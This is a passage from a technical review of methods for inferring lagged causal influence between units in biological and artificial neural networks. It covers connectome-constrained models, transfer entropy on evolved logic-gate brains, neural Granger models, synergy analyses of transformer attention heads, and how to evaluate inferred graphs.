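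The equation for the early units explains the failure. Suppose a steady stimulus holds a unit at 0.8. Leaving out the input term reduces the true equation to h(t) = 0.99 h(t−1), which predicts 0.29 after 100 steps. The real unit is still at 0.8, as the repeating rule predicts, so a search that ranks models by prediction error would reject the true circuit. A regression on the unit's own past would fit a self-connection of 1 instead of 0.99, which implies a permanent memory instead of one lasting about 100 milliseconds.

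The researchers also supplied the swimming state, because a random process in the simulation starts each bout of swimming. The equivalent for a trained network is to supply the input at every step, such as the current token's vector, along with any random choices.

### What wiring alone leaves open

A wiring diagram with known strengths can still leave the activity undetermined. Suppose a unit feeds back on itself through a connection of strength 1, but its gain g, which scales its response, is unknown:

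x(t) = g x(t−1).

After ten steps, activity has almost vanished with g = 0.5, 35% of it remains with g = 0.9, and it has grown with g = 1.1. A short recording of the unit is enough to tell which case applies.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with teacher and student networks. The student has the teacher's connections, as if from a connectome (a wiring diagram of brain tissue), but must learn properties of individual neurons, such as gains and biases. The teachers included models of two circuits in the fly brain. The journal article on this work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, concludes that a connectome is often insufficient to determine the dynamics of a network performing a specific task.

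Recording a few neurons can remove much of the ambiguity. According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, the number required depends on the dimensionality of the dynamics rather than the size of the network. If thousands of neurons follow three shared signals, recording a modest number of neurons can determine those signals, and the known connections then constrain the rest. The inference failed without the connectome, but connectivity data alone is not enough either. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, describe realistic spiking network models as necessarily underconstrained, even when they include the best available connectivity data.

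Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) obtained a more encouraging result in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* by adding a task instead of recordings. They built a network with the measured connectivity of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways and trained its unknown parameters to detect visual motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. They also found that this strategy is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected. Most trained artificial networks have dense weights, so a yes-or-no wiring diagram would be much less informative for them.

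For ordinary neurons in an artificial network, the missing gains and biases are stored in the model. But a graph of learned features, derived from their directions and average attention, does not fully determine how strongly one feature changes another on a given text. The rest must come from recording the features or intervening on them.

### Short, middle and long lags in neuroimaging

Training examples can also supply prior knowledge. In *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model called INCAMA on simulated brains with 68 regions and known connections. INCAMA estimates neural activity from scalp voltages (EEG) or blood-oxygen signals (fMRI), then infers a directed graph.

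For the EEG simulations, the researchers started from a measured map of anatomical connections. They removed the weaker half and kept each remaining connection with probability

min(1, 1.5 × normalised anatomical strength).

Each connection received a delay of

distance / conduction speed + synaptic delay,

with speeds of 6 to 12 metres per second and synaptic delays of 1 to 3 milliseconds. Two regions 60 millimetres apart thus have a delay of 6 to 13 milliseconds. If these assumptions are wrong, the model learns from the wrong kind of brain, and tests on brains simulated in the same way will not reveal it. The robustness tests changed the simulated measurement process but kept the underlying connections fixed.

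INCAMA divides its lags into three groups. For fMRI, with one image every two seconds, the short group has lags of 1 and 2 steps, the middle group 3 to 5, and the long group 6 to 10. The model is

x(t+1) = Σ_g Σ_ℓ A_ℓ^(g) x(t−ℓ) + noise,

where g is the group and ℓ a lag within it. Read literally, the equation makes each lag one step longer than its label, because it predicts step t+1 from step t−ℓ. The strength of an edge is a weighted sum over groups,

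C = Σ_g w_g Σ_ℓ |A_ℓ^(g)|,

so one weight can favour or discount a whole range of delays. If a group receives too little weight, real edges with those delays rank too low. The sum also discards the sign and the exact lag, although one can recover a lag afterwards by finding the largest coefficient.

In the final graph, Bae and colleagues give the lagged model's C a weight of only 0.1 and the output of a separate neural network, which compares summaries of each pair of regions, a weight of 0.9. They then keep the strongest edges using a top-k rule. Their code also includes a penalty based on anatomical connectivity, but they set its weight to zero in the stages that estimate the graph, so the results do not test it.

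INCAMA reached an F1 score of 0.610 on simulated fMRI, compared with 0.259 for the best existing method, and 0.643 on simulated EEG with connection strengths that changed over time, compared with 0.215. F1 combines the share of inferred edges that are correct with the share of true edges that the method finds. The main comparisons vary the estimation of neural activity and the changes in connection strength, but not the lag groups, so they do not show that the groups helped.

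The researchers also applied the trained model to fMRI recordings of 1,079 people performing movements. It found 61% of 12 well-established connections between visual and motor areas, against 14% for random graphs, but only 1.1% of its inferred edges were among those 12. They note that the inferred graphs contained 14.6% of possible edges, close to the anatomical density of about 15%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the settings list a top-k share of 15%. The fMRI lags are unlikely to be conduction times, because the shortest is at least two seconds, at least 100 times the EEG simulator's maximum delay of 20 milliseconds.

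## Nonlinear influence and lags that depend on the state

Masks, sign constraints and delay bounds treat each edge as having a fixed strength and lag. In a trained network, both can change from one step to the next. A target can stop responding to further increases in a source that is already strongly active, and the effect of one source can depend entirely on another. In a transformer, the lag depends on the text.

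### A slope that changes with the input

Suppose y(t) = tanh(s(t−1)). The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of 1 at 0 and about 0.07 at 2, so raising s by 0.1 raises y by about 0.1 when s is near 0 but by only about 0.007 when s is near 2. If s is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a linear regression gives the edge from s to y a strength of 0.61, which is the average slope over the recording. On inputs that keep s close to 2, the same regression gives about 0.07, although no weight has changed.

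A second unit can cause the same shift. If y(t) = tanh(s(t−1) + u(t−1)) and s stays close to 0, then s has a strong effect on y when u is 0 and almost none when u is 2. The strength of the edge from s to y depends on u, which a table with one number per edge cannot show.

### Sources that act only together

The effect of one source can also vanish from the data altogether. Let

c(t) = a(t−1) XOR b(t−1),

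where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If a and b are independent fair bits, c is 1 half the time whatever the value of a, and the same holds for b. Neither source alone carries any information about c, but together they carry 1 bit, which determines c completely. Flipping either source always flips c.

If a is 1 in 90% of steps, c is usually the opposite of b. Then b alone carries 0.53 bits of information about c, while a alone still carries none, because c is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of a. A pairwise analysis therefore finds the edge from b to c but misses the edge from a to c. The edge it finds has no fixed sign, since raising b lowers c when a is 1 and raises it when a is 0.

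Conditional transfer entropy detects both edges. Given b, a adds 1 bit of information with fair bits and 0.47 bits in the 90% case. But if c is the XOR of three sources, detecting any one of them requires conditioning on the other two, and in general we don't know which sources to include. Twenty binary sources have about a million joint patterns, and the recording must contain each of them many times.

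Exact XOR is probably rare among units with continuous values, but products are common. If c(t) = a(t−1) b(t−1), and a and b are independent with mean zero, then c is uncorrelated with both. Attention and the gates of recurrent networks compute products of this kind.

### Lags that follow the content

An attention head weights positions by how well their keys match the current query, so a head that links a closing bracket to its opening bracket can have a lag of 3 tokens in one sentence and 40 in another.

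A fixed-lag model can make a strong influence with a varying lag look like a weak influence spread over many lags. Let y(t) = s(t−L), where s has variance 1 and independent values at different tokens, and L is drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 20 at each token. The target y is always an exact copy of an earlier value of the source s, but a regression with 20 lags gives each lag a coefficient of 1/20 = 0.05, and together the lags explain only 5% of the variance in y.

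Changing the activation at one position can also change how well its key matches the query, which shifts attention weight to or from other positions. A unit can therefore change the lag at which other units act without contributing much to the output itself.

### Transfer entropy on evolved brains

How much these effects matter depends on how often networks use them. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami studied this in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019), using artificial brains produced by simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Each brain had 16 binary neurons connected by logic gates with two inputs and one output. One task was to detect the direction of visual motion from two sensors, and the other was to locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at two ears. They evolved 100 populations per task for 10,000 generations,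 which gave 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound locators.

When a logic gate's inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the amount of information that pairwise transfer entropy misses depends on the type of gate. At an XOR gate it misses the whole bit, because neither input alone predicts the output. The output of an AND gate has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Each input alone accounts for 0.31 bits, so the two separate measurements add up to 0.62 bits and miss 0.19. If one input of an XOR gate is the target's own past, transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to the other input, although the output depends on both. Gates that only copy or invert one input cause no error.

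The researchers then removed gates one at a time to find those that each brain needed for its task. Across these gates, pairwise transfer entropy would miss at least 1.33 bits per motion detector and account for at most 3.31 bits. For sound locators, it would miss at least 2.39 bits and account for at most 3.95 bits.

Their second test used recordings of all 16 neurons on every possible trial. They calculated the transfer entropy for every ordered pair at a lag of one step and counted any value above zero as an edge.

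| Result per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found (hit rate) | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Absent links reported (false-alarm rate) | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Average number of correct edges | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Average number of false edges | 15.2 | 34.4 |

The false-alarm rates look low because most of the 256 possible pairs, which include each neuron paired with itself, have no link. But in both tasks, more than half of the reported edges were false. Some of the false edges ran backwards, from a neuron to one that drives it, which can happen when periodic signals produce accidental correlations. Raising the threshold for an edge removed false alarms but also removed hits.

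The hit rate was higher for sound localisation even though the theoretical loss was larger there. This is possible because a hit requires only a value above zero. An AND gate, for example, counts as two hits even though the measurement leaves out part of the information.

These results depend on a reference graph that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami describe as approximate. They derived it from the wiring and from a table of each neuron's next value for all 65,536 states of the brain, which let them discard inputs that never affect that value. But a brain performing its task doesn't pass through all those states, so some of the misses may be links that had no chance to act during the recordings. The false edges are harder to explain because the conditions were unusually good. The neurons had no noise, and the researchers recorded all of them and knew that every direct effect takes exactly one step.

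### Information split between memory units

*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, a 2021 follow-up by Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, looked for the missing joint effects directly. In one task, a brain with eight memory nodes receives a random bit at each step and must report the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier on five outputs. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced a brain that did this perfectly.

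For each output, the researchers measured how much information every possible set of memory nodes held about its next value. In some of the brains, a single node was enough to predict each output. In another, the output with the longest delay depended on two nodes that together predicted it perfectly but individually carried no information about it. Any two of these three units looked independent. An XOR can therefore arise in a network that has learned a task, though these networks could use XOR gates as ready-made parts, which makes the solution easier to reach than in a language model.

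Searching all 255 non-empty sets of eight nodes is easy, but forty units form about a trillion sets. Bohm and colleagues start with the smallest sets and stop when one predicts well enough. Even pairs soon become too numerous to search, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of possible sources for every target.

A set of predictors may correlate with an output without influencing it. The researchers use the known connections to rule out some of these sets, as a structural mask would.

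### Neural networks as predictors

An alternative to testing every combination is to fit a function flexible enough to include joint effects. Tank and colleagues train a separate small neural network for each target to predict that target's next value from the past of all the series. A single network for all targets would mix the sources in shared hidden layers, so its weights would not show which source affects which target.

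The first layer of each network computes

h(t) = σ(Σₖ Wᵏ x(t−k) + bias),

where σ is a nonlinear function and column j of Wᵏ contains the weights that leave source j at lag k. If those columns are zero at every lag, source j cannot affect the prediction. Training adds a penalty for each source,

λ √(sum of the squares of all weights that leave source j),

which sets the whole group of weights to exactly zero for sources that contribute little. Zero weights are sufficient for the absence of an edge but not necessary, since non-zero weights could cancel each other further on in the network. The penalty makes that outcome less likely.

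To select lags, the method replaces this penalty with a nested one that has one term for the weights at all lags, one for lags 2 and above, one for lags 3 and above, and so on. A weight at lag 5 appears in five terms and one at lag 1 in only one, so longer lags incur a larger penalty. Each source ends up with non-zero weights up to some cutoff lag and zeros beyond it. Even a source that acts only at lag 5 gets non-zero weights at lags 1 to 5, so the cutoff gives the longest lag the model uses rather than the delay of the edge. A recurrent version of the method needs no maximum lag, but it gives no lag for the edge either.

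Tank and colleagues tested both versions on the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which

rate of change of xᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F.

The effect of xᵢ₊₁ is proportional to xᵢ₋₁ and changes sign with it, so the two influence the target jointly. The score is the probability that a real edge ranks above an absent one, which is 50% for guessing. With 1,000 time steps, the feedforward version scored 99.1% at F = 10 and 92.0% at F = 40, where the system is more chaotic. The recurrent version scored 90.0% and 96.25%, respectively. These results are strong, but they measure only whether the method found the right sources, not whether it found the right lags. The test is also easier than XOR with fair bits, because this system's variables have a positive average, which gives each source some predictive value on its own.

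A neural Granger model can represent c = a XOR b, but it outputs a list of edges. That list would include both a and b as sources of c without showing that each matters only in combination with the other.

Training a separate network for each target requires many weights. With 16,384 features, 20 lags and, as in the Lorenz test, ten hidden units per network, the first layers alone contain 54 billion weights, ten times as many as the corresponding linear model. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, give the large number of weights as a reason to train one network for all series. During some of their training runs, they randomly removed whole series from the input. They then tested an edge by comparing the trained network's errors on the target with and without the source's past.

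The smallest simulations had three series, with sources acting through tanh(|x|), a function that a linear model misses when x is symmetric around zero. With 1,000 steps, the method identified the edges perfectly when one series drove two others and when two drove a third, and it scored 0.88 out of 1 on a chain. Each result was averaged over three random datasets. This is encouraging for a method that needs less compute, but a dictionary of features has far more than three series. Like other conditional Granger tests, the method can also miss a source if another series is a copy of it.

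### A lag table for every step

None of these networks gives an edge a strength that varies over time. The Deep Convolutional Interpreter for Time Series (DCIts) does. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, predict the next value of series n by

x̂ₙ(t+1) = Σᵢ Σ_ℓ αₙᵢ_ℓ(t) xᵢ(t+1−ℓ),

where ℓ is the lag. This looks like an ordinary lagged linear model, but the coefficients depend on t. A neural network computes a new table of them from the most recent L values of every series. Each coefficient is the product of two outputs, a number between 0 and 1 that selects relevant sources and lags, and a signed number for the strength. The researchers tested the method on benchmark series with known interactions. They report that it recovered stable patterns of signs and lags, and that its forecasts were about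 as accurate as those of an established interpretable model.

In principle, such a model can track a lag that changes from token to token, with a large coefficient at lag 3 for one token and at lag 40 for another, if the window is long enough and contains the cue that determines the lag.

However, each coefficient multiplies the source's whole value, so it does not necessarily give the effect of a small change in the source. For y(t) = tanh(s(t−1)) with s at 2, a coefficient of 0.48 gives the correct prediction, since 0.48 × 2 = 0.96. The slope at that point is 0.07, so reading the coefficient as the effect of a small change in s overestimates that effect by a factor of about seven.

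The ambiguity is more serious when sources multiply. If c(t) = a(t−1) b(t−1), the model can predict c perfectly by giving a the coefficient b(t−1) and b the coefficient 0. It can do equally well by giving a the coefficient 0 and b the coefficient a(t−1), or by splitting the product equally between them. Each time step provides only one equation for many coefficients, so only the form of the network and its training favour one table of coefficients over the others. A stable result across training runs doesn't remove this ambiguity, because every run may be biased toward the same table.

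The tables are also large. At the size of Song and colleagues' language-model fit, DCIts would produce 189 million coefficients for each token. It computes them from a hidden layer of 32 numbers, so its final layer would need 6 billion weights for each of its two outputs.

### Averaged Jacobians and their cost

A smooth function has only one Jacobian at each point, so derivatives do not have this ambiguity. One can compute the Jacobian at many steps, from a fitted model or from the trained network itself, and average the results into one table. Lueckmann and colleagues used such an average to compare their models of the simulated zebrafish with the true circuit.

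Averaging the derivatives over steps brings back some of the original problems. If s is close to 0 in half the steps and close to 2 in the other half, the average slope of the tanh is 0.54, which is wrong in both conditions. A linear regression on the same data gives 0.48, because it also fits the difference between the two conditions. For the product of a and b, the derivative with respect to b is a, so its average is zero if a has mean zero. Averaging absolute values instead gives 0.80 when a is Gaussian with variance 1, which recovers the edge but not its sign. For a lag that moves among 20 values, the average derivative is 0.05 at each lag, the same as the regression coefficient.

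The distribution of the derivatives is more informative than their average. A slope that is nearly always 0.54 and one that switches between 1 and 0.07 can have the same average, but they describe different edges. Another option is to average the derivatives separately for different states, such as tokens inside and outside quotation marks.

Song and colleagues explained their choice of a linear model by measuring the time and memory needed to compute Jacobians in IDOL, a method that learns nonlinear dynamics between hidden variables and computes a Jacobian during training. Both grew faster than linearly with the number of dimensions, and the computation exceeded the capacity of a modern GPU above about 1,000 dimensions. They estimated that a single evaluation would take about ten seconds at several thousand dimensions. Training needs millions of evaluations, and one million at that speed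 would take about 116 days.

In their comparison, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS, another nonlinear method, failed to scale beyond 16. Their model is linear, so its Jacobian follows directly from its coefficients. This allowed it to run at 1,024 dimensions, with computing time that grew linearly.

This is a strong argument against nonlinear methods that need a Jacobian at every training step, but a weaker one against computing Jacobians after training. A thousand evaluations of ten seconds each take less than three hours, if the hardware has enough memory or one computes each Jacobian a few rows at a time.

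### Nonlinear latent models

IDOL belongs to a group of methods that infer hidden variables and their influence on each other without assuming linearity. The main attraction of these methods is their theorems about what unlimited data can determine. Song and colleagues adapted the conditions for their linear model from this work. In the nonlinear case, the theorems guarantee recovery of each hidden variable only up to an invertible transformation of its own, so a method might return z³ instead of z. Such a transformation preserves the pattern of edges but can change their slopes. A nonlinear latent model can therefore establish that an edge exists without giving it a unique strength.

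In *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow*, Li, Zhang and Zheng (2026) prove a theorem about a coarser target, which they call the structural role of a hidden variable. In their model, each hidden variable depends on the hidden variables one step earlier and on random noise, and the observed series form groups, such as the participants in a meeting. A hidden variable's role consists of which groups express it, whether anything in the previous step influences it, and whether it influences anything in the next.

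Earlier results could identify some of these properties separately, but each used its own arbitrary numbering of the hidden variables, so variable 3 in one result might be variable 7 in another. The new theorem gives conditions under which a single numbering works for all the properties at a given time.

The proof detects influence through the second derivatives

∂² log p(z(t+1) | z(t)) / ∂zⱼ(t+1) ∂zᵢ(t),

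where p is the probability density of the next state given the present one. The theorem assumes that this derivative is non-zero somewhere exactly when variable i influences variable j. It also requires the derivatives to vary enough to separate the edges from one another, and the learned model to have no more groups per variable and no more active variables than the true one.

The variation condition excludes some familiar models. If the next state is any function f of the present one plus independent Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the second derivative is the slope of f divided by the noise variance, which does not depend on the next state. The theorem for outgoing influence requires this derivative to vary with the next state whenever there is more than one edge, so it does not cover these models in that case. A trained network whose next state is determined exactly by its present one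 has no transition density unless the input supplies the randomness.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not identify a lag graph. It can show that one hidden variable sends influence and another receives it without showing that the first influences the second. The main result covers only lag 1. Li and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and recordings of meetings, not on activations.

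### Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

Two studies from 2026 used information theory to look for joint effects in language models, without learning any hidden variables. Both start from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, two copies of a fair bit have 1 bit of redundancy about that bit, and two independent fair bits have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR.

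Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied an extension of this idea to the series of head output lengths that they recorded during text generation. For each pair of heads, they took the information that the two lengths at one token carry about the two lengths at the next,

I(x₁(t), x₂(t); x₁(t+1), x₂(t+1)),

and divided it into 16 parts according to how the pair holds the information before and after the step. They used two of these. One is information that is synergistic at both tokens, the other is information that is redundant at both. Averaging over all partners gave each head a synergy and a redundancy score, and they ranked the heads by the difference between their positions on the two scales.

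In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, heads in the middle layers ranked as most synergistic, and those in early and late layers as most redundant. The same pattern appeared in a DeepSeek model when the researchers analyzed experts (blocks of neurons that the model activates selectively) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

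Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same output lengths, the same one-step lag and the same two parts of the information, which they call composition and preservation. They recorded the models' answers to ten school mathematics questions. Composition was again highest in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, and four other models had a similar pattern. When they used the layers' blocks of neurons as units instead of heads, composition increased more gradually and peaked later, so the exact location of the peak depends on the choice of units.

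Neither analysis produces a lag graph, because the scores have no direction and cover only one lag, and averaging over partners removes the information about which pairs interact. A head that copies from 40 tokens back can contribute only through the information its output length carries about the next token. The text also influences every head, so two heads whose outputs both grow longer within a quotation can have a high redundancy score without affecting each other. Zhang and colleagues add that analyzing pairs may miss interactions among larger groups of heads.

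### What a Gaussian estimator measures

The scores also depend on how one estimates the information. A Gaussian estimator uses the formula

I(X; Y) = ½ log₂ [det Σ_X · det Σ_Y / det Σ_XY],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix. It needs relatively little data, but it sees nothing except covariances. For the XOR of two fair bits, all the covariances between sources and target are zero, and the estimate is 0 bits where the true synergy is 1 bit. If a is 1 in 90% of steps, the formula credits b with 0.74 bits, more than the true 0.53, and a still with none.

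A Gaussian estimator can report a different sort of synergy, one that arises even when the sources' effects simply add. Let y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where all three terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The slope for x₁ is 1 whatever the value of x₂. Each source alone carries 0.29 bits about y, and the two together carry 0.79. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. The rule therefore also gives 0.29 bits of redundancy, even though the sources are independent.

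A high synergy score is therefore evidence of an XOR-like interaction only if the estimator can detect one. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used an existing implementation by the developers of the decomposition but do not name the estimator. The definitions in Zhang and colleagues are compatible with either a Gaussian estimator or one based on binned values. Binning would detect XOR but needs far more data. Dividing two heads' lengths at two successive tokens into three levels each gives 81 combinations, and a 100-token reply contains only 99 transitions.

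Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy. Zhang and colleagues state the smaller-amount rule. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues instead take the smaller amount separately for each outcome of the target and then average. Bohm and colleagues reject decompositions built on such outcome-specific amounts because the amounts are not additive, and use ordinary mutual information between sets of units.

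### Removing synergistic heads

Interventions give the scores some independent support. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The intact and altered models were given the same text, so differences could not build up through different word choices. In all four models tested, switching off the most synergistic units first changed the probabilities more than a random order did. Adding noise to the top quarter of synergistic units also reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random units, and adding it to redundant units reduced accuracy least.

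They also trained only half of a small model's heads at a time. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the redundant half, over five runs of each. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from a Gemma model. Accuracy fell most when they removed composition-oriented heads first, less when they started with random heads, and least when they started with preservation-oriented heads.

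These experiments show that the rankings identify heads that matter, but the heads may matter because of their position in the network rather than their synergy. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues drew their random heads from the whole model. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads in the same layer would separate the two explanations. Removing a single head also cannot confirm that a particular pair acts jointly.

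One of the layer experiments by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring lagged influence, because it changes the computation at earlier tokens and records the effect at later ones. They skipped a layer while the model read the prompt, then ran every layer normally while it wrote the answer. Later layers still behaved differently during the answer, and the change tended to be largest when the skipped layer was in the middle of the network. Skipping the layer can affect the answer through attention to the altered prompt positions, and through any generated words that differ as a result. The experiment covers whole layers and combines all lags.

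## Testing a lag graph without a reference

Skipping a whole layer shows that the layer matters for later tokens. Each edge of a lag graph is a much narrower claim, for example that one unit in layer 3 changes another in layer 6 four tokens later. Scoring these edges requires the correct lag graph as ground truth. Experts in fields such as climate science have drawn graphs for this purpose, but according to *TimeGraph* (2025), these are often a consensus or a strong prior that can't be verified. All of a trained network's weights are available, so it may seem that its correct lag graph is available too.

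### What the weights leave undecided

The weights determine everything the network computes, but not which summary of the computation is the right one. Suppose

B(t) = 0.5 A₁(t−1) − 0.5 A₂(t−1),

and an experimenter treats the average of A₁ and A₂ as one unit. Adding 2 to A₁ raises this average by 1 and raises B by 1. Adding 2 to A₂ also raises the average by 1 but lowers B by 1, and adding 1 to both leaves B unchanged. The edge from the group to B therefore has no single correct strength. The length of an attention head's output has the same problem, because there are many ways to make a vector longer.

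An edge's strength can vary with the input, so its average depends on the choice of texts. An edge with strength 0.4 in computer code and 0 in prose averages 0.04 in a corpus with 10% code and 0.2 in one with 50%. The strength also depends on the kind of intervention. Let y(t) = s(t−1), where s stays between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting s to zero lowers y by about 5, while replacing s with its value from another text changes y by at most 0.2. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, zeroing neurons and resampling their values led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

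A description of a network doesn't need edges between units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that grouped the hidden activity of recurrent networks into discrete states and described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads symbols.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how often explanations are unique in networks that had learned Boolean functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits in pretrained models were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

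For given units, texts and size of change δ, the average interventional effect at each lag, divided by δ, does have a single value, and it can be measured. One altered run gives the effect of one source on every recorded unit at every later position. With 1,000 texts, the whole table takes 100,000 altered runs for 100 units, which is feasible for a small model, and about 16 million for 16,384 features. In neuroscience, *Connectomes* draws a similar distinction between the connectome and an "effectome" of how strongly neurons affect one another, which only perturbation can recover.

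When this table is too expensive, researchers use substitutes for ground truth. Each of them checks something different.

### Simulated data with planted delays

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the edges and lags, generates activity from them and checks whether the method recovers them. If it does, the method works on data that follow the simulation's equations, though it may have succeeded by exploiting a shortcut in those equations.

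Suppose x affects y and y affects z within the same time step, each time with strength 0.8, and every unit receives noise of variance 1. The variances of x, y and z are then 1, 1.64 and 2.05, so sorting the units by variance gives the direction of both edges.

Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, measured how much this shortcut helps. They generated series of 1,000 steps from nine graphs with four to eight variables and maximum lags of two to four steps. On the linear data, DYNOTEARS, a method that fits same-step and lagged edges together, had an F1 score of 0.99, and a simple regression that sorted the variables by variance had 0.93. They then gave every variable the same variance, which left the true graphs unchanged. DYNOTEARS dropped to 0.82 and the sorting method to 0.81, while the same regression with a random order scored 0.79.

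The shortcut affects only same-step edges, since time already gives the direction of lagged ones. In a transformer, layer order can also give the direction, but not between features within one layer, so a simulation used to validate a method for such features should at least standardise the series. Ferdous and Gani also tuned most methods by comparing each method's output on separate data with the true graph. They acknowledge that this makes the scores optimistic, because nobody can tune a method this way when the graph is unknown.

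### How many reported edges are real

A planted graph allows one to count hits and false alarms, but these rates can give a misleading impression if real edges are rare. Among 100 units there are 9,900 possible directed edges. Suppose 495 are real, and a method finds 80% of them while wrongly reporting 5% of the absent ones. It then reports

0.80 × 495 = 396 true edges and
0.05 × 9,405 ≈ 470 false edges.

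Its precision, the share of reported edges that are real, is 396/866, or about 46%. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami found the same pattern in the brains they evolved, where false-alarm rates were low but false edges outnumbered true ones.

| Real edges | False-alarm rate | True edges reported | False edges reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | 5% per pair | 396 | 470 | 46% |
| 99 | 5% per pair | 79 | 490 | 14% |
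| 495 | 0.5% per pair | 396 | 47 | 89% |
| 495 | 5% at each of 20 lags | 396 | 6,033 | 6% |

The bottom row assumes that the 20 tests are independent and that any positive result counts as an edge. Two units with no true edge between them then have a 64% chance of showing one at some lag.

A method that reports few false edges in a small simulation may therefore still report many in a large network. Even in Ferdous and Gani's small graphs, a linear Granger test recovered 65% of the real edges on average, but about 67% of the edges it reported were false. They consider this consistent with the test's difficulty separating direct effects from those that pass through another variable.

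### Reporting lag errors apart from edge errors

A method can find the right pair of units but the wrong lag. Suppose two methods each report 500 edges, of which 400 connect the right pairs. One gets all 400 lags right and the other only 200. If only pairs count, both have a precision of 80%. If an edge counts only when its lag is also correct, the second method drops to 40%, and we can't tell from this figure alone whether the low precision comes from wrong pairs or wrong lags.

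*Causal-INSIGHT* (Redden, Wang and Li, 2026) scores edges and lags separately. Its lag score, precision of delay, is the share of correctly identified edges that also have the correct lag. On simulated series in which one variable affects another through a mediator, an existing method, TCDF, got the lag right for every edge it correctly identified, but its F1 score for edges was only 0.56. One version of the Causal-INSIGHT method scored 0.79 for lags and 0.86 for edges. Which method is better depends on whether the user cares more about edges or lags.

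The precision of delay should be compared with a baseline, because if 70% of the real edges have a lag of 1, a method that always answers 1 scores 70%. An error of one token lowers the score as much as an error of fifteen, so studies should also report the typical size of the error.

### Networks whose weights are the target

A trained network with recorded neurons can provide a more realistic test than a simulation with planted edges, because the activity comes from a network that has learned a task, as in the tests of MR-LFADS, rather than from the fitted model's own equations. The researcher fits a lagged model to the activity and compares the result with the network's weights or, in the spiking networks of Queant and colleagues, with the trained delays.

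The comparison must use the right target. Suppose a linear recurrent network has recorded units r and hidden units h. Its weight matrix has four blocks, such as W_rh for connections from hidden to recorded units. With no outside input, the correct effects among the recorded units are

lag 1: W_rr
lag 2: W_rh W_hr
lag 3: W_rh W_hh W_hr,

with another factor of W_hh for each further lag. Scoring the inferred graph against W_rr alone would count every correct edge at lag 2 or above as false.

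Passing this test is good evidence that the method works for neurons in similar networks with similar inputs. It is weaker evidence that the method works for learned features in a transformer, where no weight matrix gives the correct edges and the same text drives all the units.

### Predicting held-out activity

Predicting held-out activity is the most convenient substitute test because it requires no reference graph. Good predictions show that a model has captured regularities in that kind of recording, but a model can predict well without the correct edges, as Lueckmann and colleagues' models of the simulated zebrafish showed.

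Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, examined a stronger result, in which a model recovers the hidden state as well as the recordings. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical activity of a squid's nerve fibre with equations for its voltage and three hidden variables, called gates, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate x follows

dx/dt = (x_∞(V) − x) / τ(V),

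where V is the voltage, x_∞ is the value the gate approaches, and τ is the time it takes to get there.

The researchers simulated these equations and trained models on current and voltage alone. They then fitted a decoder to estimate gate values from each model's hidden state and the voltage. In one set of tests, where the experimenter imposed the voltage, the decoder estimated the fast sodium gate m with an R² above 0.99.

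The researchers checked the mechanism by using the chain rule to convert the model's dynamics into a rate of change for m, then comparing that rate with the one given by the true equation at the same points.

| Hidden dimensions | R² for m, voltage alone | R² for m, voltage and hidden state | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
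| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

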